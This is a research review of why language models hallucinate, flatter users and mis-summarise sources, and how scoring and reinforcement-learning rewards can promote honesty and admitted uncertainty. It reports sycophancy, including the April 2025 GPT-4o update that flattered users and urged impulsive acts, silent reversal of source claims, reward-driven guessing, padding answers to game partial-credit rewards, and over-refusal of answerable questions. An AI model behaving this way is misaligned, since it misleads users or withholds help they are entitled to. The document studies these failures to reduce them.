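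Kalai and colleagues' main illustration is the 2025 SimpleQA comparison, in which o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini despite making far more errors. For the version of the paper in *Nature*, they ran a similar comparison themselves, then repeated it with an added instruction telling the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

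| Model | Told how scoring works? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | no | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | no | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer. Ordinary accuracy scoring had penalised it for abstaining.

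Another experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, which would count as a decline in a ranking by accuracy. But when each wrong answer lost a point, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

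Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in every question so that a model can work out how confident it should be before answering. When they did this with penalties of three and nine points, all four models, answering without the consistency check, had negative average scores, which is worse than if they had never answered. This complicates the incentive argument, because the models guessed too much even when the question stated the penalty. They must also have misjudged their chances of being right or answered despite low confidence.

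No experiment has yet compared models developed under different scoring rules, so it is unknown how much hallucination the benchmarks cause. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked in 2025, released its small GPT-5 model although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. Developers can evidently accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors.

### Have tests begun to penalise wrong answers?

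Some language model benchmarks penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience has subtracted a point for each one since its launch in November 2025, and Kalai and colleagues cite a similar net score in Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Human exams did this long before. The American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have too.

These changes mostly affect tests of factual recall. Kalai and colleagues criticize the general benchmarks that dominate rankings, but their review of those benchmarks dates from June 2025 and doesn't cover later changes. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, include calibration error as well as accuracy, but models get no credit for abstaining. Measuring calibration is a poor substitute for penalizing wrong answers, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence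 would have a calibration error of zero.

Even a test that records abstentions can reward guessing. OpenAI designed SimpleQA to favour models that give as many correct answers and as few wrong ones as possible, but developers often quote only the accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. A one-point penalty for a wrong answer also still rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong. That may be reasonable for a question about what an acronym means, but it is far too lenient for one about the load limit of a lift.

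## How does ordinary reinforcement learning affect factual accuracy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People usually prefer true answers when they can recognise them, so the method can make a model more truthful. When they can't tell which answer is true, it may reward a confident falsehood or agreement with a mistaken user.

### How RLHF works

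*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

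Developers commonly fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to increase the predicted probability of the choices raters actually made.

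The reinforcement learning step then maximises the average, over the answers *y* that the model generates, of

*r*(*y*) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

- *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer.
- *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that it gave before reinforcement learning.
- *β* sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without a penalty, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

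Suppose a user asks when Agnes Tolley was born, and the model has two possible answers:

- A: "Agnes Tolley was born on 14 May 1871."
- B: "I am not sure when Agnes Tolley was born."

Answer A is false, since she was born on 14 March. But raters who can't check the date may find A more helpful than B. If 70% of them prefer A, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's score above B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

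The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.85/*β*). If the fine-tuned model gave each answer half the time, the optimised model gives the false date 70% of the time with *β* = 1, which matches how often raters preferred it, and more than 99.9% of the time with *β* = 0.1. Optimisation can thus make the model almost always give an answer that raters only moderately prefer. The reward also doesn't favour the correct date over the false one, because raters who can't check dates would score both alike.

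### Gains in truthfulness

In practice, raters can recognise many errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT still invented facts and sometimes hedged at length on simple questions.

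Preference data can contain a signal for truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) scored pairs of answers on 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected human choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful answers.

Models released since then rarely abandon well-established facts when a user disputes them. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight current models a question, then had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three more turns. By the end, the models had adopted the wrong answer in only 1.3% of the conversations about such facts. When the user instead pushed for approval of a personal choice, the models gave it in 77% of conversations. Approval may sometimes be the right response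 to a personal choice, but the contrast suggests that post-training has made models resist pressure only on particular kinds of question.

### More errors at high confidence

OpenAI's 2023 measurements showed that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for the same effect in five pairs of small open models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. Every model answered 22,267 factual questions. The researchers calculated a model's confidence from the average probability of the tokens in its answer, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these confident wrong answers as their base models.

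The paper's figures are inconsistent, which makes the size of the increase in confident errors less certain. Confident errors in Qwen3-8B rose 35-fold in the main comparison but tenfold in a separate test of prompt formats. Overall accuracy fell after post-training in the main comparison but rose in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increased in every set of figures, however, and a smaller increase remained when the post-trained models received the question in a plain format without the usual chat markers.

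A rising count of confident errors can also be misleading, because a model that becomes more confident about everything will be confident in more of its right answers too. The table shows results for Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a public checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each stage of training. The middle columns are shares of all questions, and the last column is calculated from them.

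| Latest stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | about 96% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 13.3% | 1.2% | about 92% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | about 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | about 87% |

Confident errors rose almost 14-fold, but most confident answers were still right at the end. Among answers given with a confidence of 95% or more, the error rate rose from about one in 25 to about one in seven.

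Huang and colleagues then tested whether fixes applied while a model answers could remove the confident errors of another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They counted a fix as usable only if it kept at least 97% of the correct answers.

| Fix | Confident errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to admit doubt | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Ask the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
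| Sample several answers and compare them | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrast the predictions of middle and late layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Reject answers whose token probabilities are spread out | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The first two fixes missed the 97% requirement by a wide margin, and the others removed few errors. Comparing repeated answers had helped the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to the questions that post-trained models had confidently answered wrong, and the models repeated the same false name for 68.4% of the errors.

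### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user seems to want rather than to what is true. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

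OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changing the weights of two reward signals can favor flattery over honest criticism, even if neither signal is absurd. A user shares a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest criticism 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the criticism scores higher overall, at 0.84 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.60.

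OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results looked good in its standard evaluations and in a small trial, where users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The user trial was a weak safeguard because, like the new reward, it relied on whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

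OpenAI's explanation, which it calls an early assessment, does not make clear how much of the problem the thumbs signal caused. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

### Does preference training create sycophancy?

A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer agreeable answers and training passes this preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested whether raters have this preference in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three public datasets of human comparisons between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws raters from five countries.

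Much of this preference was reasonable, since users are often right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

A weak preference can have a large effect once a model is optimised for it. HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. In the two-answer example with *β* = 0.1, optimising for a 55% preference would raise a model's rate of agreement from 50% to about 88%. This figure is only an illustration, because many other rewards affect the same answers in real training.

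But the behaviour can start without preference training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 checkpoints from early pretraining to release. They gave each checkpoint a short moral account, such as one where the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and inserted a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. A user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model dropped its verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

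In most of the models, this effect was already present before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, a fully open model, the effect rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added text containing instructions and responses near the end of pretraining. Post-training then increased the effect in some models and reduced it in others, with a median change of 11 points.

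Post-training affected which questions a model changed its verdict on when given an opposing opinion. On the peanut account, the opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own version, although both models were trained from the same Llama base. A safety test on one model can therefore miss the weaknesses of another built on the same base.

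Huang and Cai used 240 English items with two possible verdicts and counted any change of verdict, even from bad to good. Their measure is therefore closer to a lack of firmness than to strict sycophancy. The form of the pressure affects the result even for finished models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found almost no correlation between how much ten leading models shifted when a user stated the opposite opinion and how much they shifted when a user merely questioned the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often under one form of stated opinion, but only 5 points more under a mild challenge.

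Training is only part of the cause of inappropriate agreement with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without changing the models' weights.

### Models that change what a source says

A summary should report what a document claims, even when the claim is false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether post-training interferes with this grounding. They built 940 pairs of documents that presented their main claim as the result of a large study. In each pair, one document made a claim models generally accept, and the other was alike except that it made a conflicting claim. A language model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary could still pass if it added a clearly separate disclaimer.

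All 22 models and training checkpoints reported the conflicting claims less reliably, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, this gap was 4.2 points after fine-tuning on examples and 31.2 after preference training. On documents about safety-sensitive subjects, such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of accurate summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share that stated the opposite of the source without indicating a change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

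The size of the gap doesn't show how deceptive the failures are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but its most common failure on safety-sensitive documents was refusing the task, which a user can see, and it silently reversed only 1.3% of the claims. Reversals also nearly disappeared when the researchers gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When simply asked for a summary, the models misreported 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly by weakening the claims, such as by writing that a post "alleges" something it states as fact. Silent reversal may therefore be a risk mainly with formal, authoritative documents, which are also where an inaccurate summary could do the most harm.

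### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Some reinforcement learning needs no human raters. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known solution, and for code it can run tests. A confident wrong answer then gets no reward. But if "I don't know" also gets no reward, guessing is still the better strategy, as it is on a benchmark that scores only accuracy.

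Reinforcement learning can spoil the calibration of a model's token probabilities even when the checker that grades its answers makes no mistakes. Suppose that on a certain type of problem, a well-calibrated model gives its best candidate answer a probability of 40% and two others 30% each. If it picks answers in those proportions, it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. If it always picks the best candidate, it is right 40% of the time and earns more reward. Training therefore pushes that candidate's probability toward 100%, so the token probabilities no longer match the 40% chance that the answer is right.

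The last stage of Tülu 3's training fits this pattern, since training on checkable tasks increased both the model's confident right answers and its confident wrong ones. But one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, drew attention to the possibility that reinforcement learning might weaken factual recall. Both are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They hallucinated more than the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people. Finished models differ in size and training data as well as in their reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't identify the cause. OpenAI's later SimpleQA results suggest that not all reasoning models have this problem to the same degree, since gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed far less often than o4-mini.

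Reasoning clearly helps when a model can check a claim for itself, though this kind of checking can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthday. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues included logic puzzles in which refuting the user's wrong answer meant combining at least four clues. With reasoning switched off, the eight models adopted the wrong answer in 29.7% of conversations. The rate was 35.5% for puzzles they could not solve, but only 3.5% for puzzles they could. Much of the apparent sycophancy here is a model deferring to the user because it has no answer of its own. When the researchers gave two of the models maximum reasoning, adoption fell to zero, from 19.2% in one and 12.5% in the other.

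### Is the method or the reward to blame?

The best evidence on sycophancy and misreported sources suggests that they result from what developers reward. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the comparisons used in preference training so that accurate summaries of conflicting claims counted as preferred rather than rejected. When they repeated the training with the same algorithm, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing safety examples from post-training instead reduced the overall gap by less than two points and cut the model's safety score from 80.1 to 48.4.

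Bhattacharjee and colleagues also held the algorithm constant and varied the reward. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

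Overconfidence is harder to attribute to the reward alone. Tülu 3's confident errors had already quadrupled after fine-tuning on examples, before any reinforcement learning. They rose again in preference training, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues point out that DPO's penalty keeps shrinking as the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers move further apart, so training keeps pushing them apart. Their argument assumes that each comparison has one fixed winner. If the data included raters' disagreements, such as the 70–30 split over Tolley's birthday, the penalty would be smallest at a finite separation.

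Huang and colleagues also tested a limit on this separation in Mistral 7B. After eight passes through the training data, the model trained with the limit made 35% fewer confident errors than the one trained with standard DPO. After one pass, the difference was only 2.4%, so the limit mainly prevents damage from prolonged training.

No one has yet separated the two causes completely. That would require training matched models with different algorithms on identical data, as Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge for their own results. But the perfect-checker example shows that part of the problem would remain under any algorithm that successfully maximises a reward for correct answers alone.

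## Can reinforcement learning reward truth and admitted ignorance?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to admit ignorance if a wrong answer earns a lower reward than "I don't know". The larger the difference, the more confident the model should be before it answers.

### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

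*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, making answering better than abstaining, only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% with *L* = 1 and 75% with *L* = 3. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about Agnes Tolley's birthday, answering gains an average of 0.2 points under the one-point penalty but loses 0.6 under the three-point penalty, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

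If *L* = 0, the threshold is zero, which is why the usual reward for tasks with checkable answers encourages guessing. Deducting a point for every response that is not correct does not help, because abstentions lose the point too.

Stating the penalty in each question is not enough, since the models that Kalai and colleagues tested still guessed too much. Including the penalty in the training reward lets a model learn, over thousands of questions, when its guesses tend to be wrong.

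### Training with a one-point penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models with *L* = 1. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a group consists of a wrong answer and an abstention, a right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so the comparison has no effect on training. With the penalty, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely, while abstentions grouped with right answers score below average and become less likely.

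The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without any retrieved documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, one-point penalty | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

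With the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining, as expected from the threshold. The penalty removed almost two-thirds of the original model's errors but lowered the share of right answers by 1.4 percentage points.

In another experiment, this time with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues kept the scores for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 but varied the score for abstaining. Answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which gives the thresholds in the table.

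| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a score of 0 works best. But their measure of success subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it favours the model trained with that same penalty. If it subtracted three points instead, the model trained with a score of 0.5 would do better, with 3 points per 100 questions against −2 for the model trained with a score of 0.

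The results also give a rough check on whether models answer at the predicted thresholds. Raising the score for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the lost answers were right, within the expected range of 50% to 75%. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 removed answers of which only 13% were right, below the expected range of 25% to 50%. The model with the lowest threshold was apparently still answering questions on which it had very little chance of being right. These percentages are approximate because they come from net differences between separately trained models.

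### Rewarding honest confidence

A fixed penalty trains one threshold into the model, although some questions call for more certainty than others. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state its confidence with every answer, so that users can decide which answers to trust. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), combines correctness with the Brier score:

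reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is the penalty for misstating confidence. It is zero when *q* = *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating its confidence honestly. Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If a model has an 80% chance of being right about Tolley's birthday, its average reward is 0.64 if it states 80%, 0.60 if it states 100% and 0.55 if it states 50%.

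The correctness term discourages a model from deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. That strategy would get a perfect score under the Brier score alone. Under RLCR it earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt with some chance of success earns on average. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it would make the strategy worthwhile again. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would then earn an average of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0.

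Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

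| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model with the right-or-wrong reward is a weak baseline because it was not trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline adds a second model trained to estimate whether the first model's answers are right. This reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, not much higher than RLCR's. But it requires running two models, and its discrimination was worse than RLCR's.

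RLCR takes more compute to run because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the analysis, they averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error rose only to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write the same analysis barely helped, leaving its error at 0.34.

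### Why accuracy can fall while calibration improves

Models trained with RLCR can lose accuracy if training continues too long. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train the base model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, peaked after about 400 training steps and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving.

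This does not contradict the proof, which identifies the responses with the highest reward but does not guarantee that training will find them. The square in *p*² may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this explanation. If a model improves its chance on a problem from 10% to 20%, its average reward rises by 0.10 under a right-or-wrong reward but only by 0.03 under RLCR with honest confidence. An improvement from 80% to 90% raises it by 0.17 under RLCR. RLCR thus offers little reward for progress on problems the model usually fails.

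RLCR failed differently on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which stated only 0%, 10% or 20% confidence on the training problems.

### Training that collapses into constant abstention

Arora and colleagues propose another method, GracefulRL, which trains the model to abstain or take some other safe action when it is unlikely to succeed. The reward is 1 for a success, *c* for the safe action and 0 for an error. Answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of success, *p*, is greater than *c*, so *c* is the threshold for answering. Setting *c* to 0.8 is equivalent to a penalty of *L* = 4.

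Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems and abstaining earns 0.4. The average attempt earns only 0.2, so training at first makes the model more likely to abstain on almost every problem, before it has learned which ones it can solve. Once it abstains 99.9% of the time, it rarely generates a right answer to learn from. With *c* = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B ended up abstaining on every training problem.

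Lowering *c* can cause the opposite failure. In a maze with a distant goal and a safe square that was easy to reach, a small navigation network used only the safe square when *c* was 0.3 or more, but stopped using it when *c* was 0.1.

GracefulRL keeps the same ranking of outcomes but maximises a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) ln P(right) + *c* ln(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight. If a model's rate of right answers rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, its average reward increases by at most 0.001, but ln P(right) increases by 0.69. With *c* = 0.4, the 1.7B model trained this way solved 21% of its training problems and abstained on 58%.

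The logarithms also make the threshold less abrupt. When *p*, the chance of being right, is at least *c*, the best policy is still to answer every time. When *p* is lower, the best policy is to answer a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, that means answering 40% of the time, whereas a model maximising average reward would always abstain.

A single 4B model learned five levels of caution, each linked to a short instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, moving from the least cautious setting to the most cautious reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. At the most cautious setting, the model therefore declined at least 73% of the problems, and no more than about two-thirds of the answers it gave were right. This is a large improvement, but still well below the 80% one might expect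 from *c* = 0.8. The softened threshold could explain part of the shortfall.

GracefulRL also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR when the researchers discarded RLCR's low-confidence answers. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RLCR, because Arora and colleagues used its 4B checkpoint from step 800, well after the model's accuracy on AIME had peaked. They chose that checkpoint by its Brier score on a separate set of problems.

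Rewarding caution can increase success when a mistake ends the task. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, a 4B model trained with *c* = 0.5 won 77.4% of its games and lost 6.0% through errors such as revealing a mine. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and lost 17.0% through errors. The researchers suggest that safe moves kept the game in positions that were easier to win.

### Checking long answers against documents

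A biography of Tolley may contain dozens of claims, so it can't be compared with a single correct answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, check such answers against web pages. They collected up to ten pages in advance for each training prompt. When the model generates an answer, a search program selects the eight passages most relevant to it, and a larger language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer. The reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. The model being trained does not receive these pages.

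The binary reward is 0 if an answer contains even one contradiction, because partial credit is easy to exploit. VeriScore, the finer-grained alternative in Chen and colleagues' experiments, rewards the share of claims that the documents support. If a biography of Tolley makes ten claims and two are false, it scores 80%. Adding ten safe statements, such as that botanists study plants, raises the score to 90% without correcting anything. The binary reward stays at 0 until both errors are gone. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with VeriScore did drift toward vague or irrelevant truths. They also tried setting a passing threshold for VeriScore, counting only contradicted claims as errors, and rating factuality from 0 to 10. All three led to poorer answers than the binary reward.

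The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. On AlpacaEval, a language model judges the quality of open-ended answers.

| Measure | Before | VeriScore | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
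| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of general skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The two rewards removed false claims from long answers almost equally well, but the binary reward did better on short questions and on the quality of open-ended answers. In biographies, the binary reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography therefore still contained about five false claims.

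Chen and colleagues stopped training if a score on any general-skills test fell by more than 10%. This helps to explain why the skills survived, so the evidence on general skills is less clear than it looks. The rule also does not seem to have protected both models equally, since the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%.

### Short answers and errors that the checker misses

"I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it gets a binary reward of 1, the same as a fully correct answer. With this reward alone, the confidence threshold for answering would be 100%, because any answer with some risk of error gets a lower average reward than abstaining. The model continues to answer only because training also applies the drift penalty used in RLHF. When this penalty was too weak, the model produced very short, uninformative answers. Tripling it solved the problem, but the right strength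 has to be found by trial and error, whereas *L* can be set from the harm an error would do.

The contradiction check also misses false claims about anything the documents don't cover. If the pages about Tolley don't mention her education, the model can invent a school for her without being penalized. Chen and colleagues discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three web pages, so the training concentrated on well-documented subjects, although models are most likely to lack knowledge of poorly documented ones.

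Even a simple checker can weaken the penalty by accepting wrong answers. If it marks a share *f* of wrong answers as right, the average penalty for a wrong answer falls from *L* to *L*(1 − *f*) − *f*. With *L* = 1 and a checker that accepts one wrong answer in five, the penalty is 0.6 and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 50% to 37.5%. If the checker accepts half, the penalty disappears and guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Damani and colleagues found that checker errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they used only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

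Better checking also takes more computing power. The binary reward needs one pass of the checking model per answer, which made it two to four times as fast as VeriScore's claim-by-claim method. It still required a 32-billion-parameter checker, four times the size of the largest model the researchers trained with it. For mathematics, GracefulRL needs only a program that compares answers, but cautious settings may require more attempts per problem. In the maze with *c* = 0.8, training collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64.

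### When models decline too much

A model over-refuses when it declines questions it could have answered correctly. The clearest example is a model that Wei and colleagues trained with R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method, to compare with their own reinforcement learning method. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if none was right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model answered 83.0% of the questions correctly. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and answered 2.4% correctly. The model trained with reinforcement learning declined 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly.

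But reinforcement learning can cause over-refusal. The one-point penalty hardly affected the number of right answers from Llama, but it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's by almost one in five. Across four sets of factual questions without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

After training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but its accuracy on all questions fell from about 20% to 18%. Training had not erased the facts from the model. When Chen and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.2% before training.

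### Does learned caution carry over to new subjects?

Caution learned on one set of factual questions seems to carry over to others. After training on CRAG alone, Llama's wrong answers on HotpotQA without retrieval fell from 53.9% to 18.9%, while its right answers fell by less than a percentage point. On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, with almost no change in right answers.

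Calibrated confidence carries over less well to other kinds of questions. RLCR's calibration error outside HotpotQA was 0.21, about the same as that of the invented overconfident model, whose answers were 10 to 30 points less accurate than its stated confidence implied. After RLCR training on mathematics, the error on other subjects was 0.25. Adding fine-tuning on examples of written doubt reduced this to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

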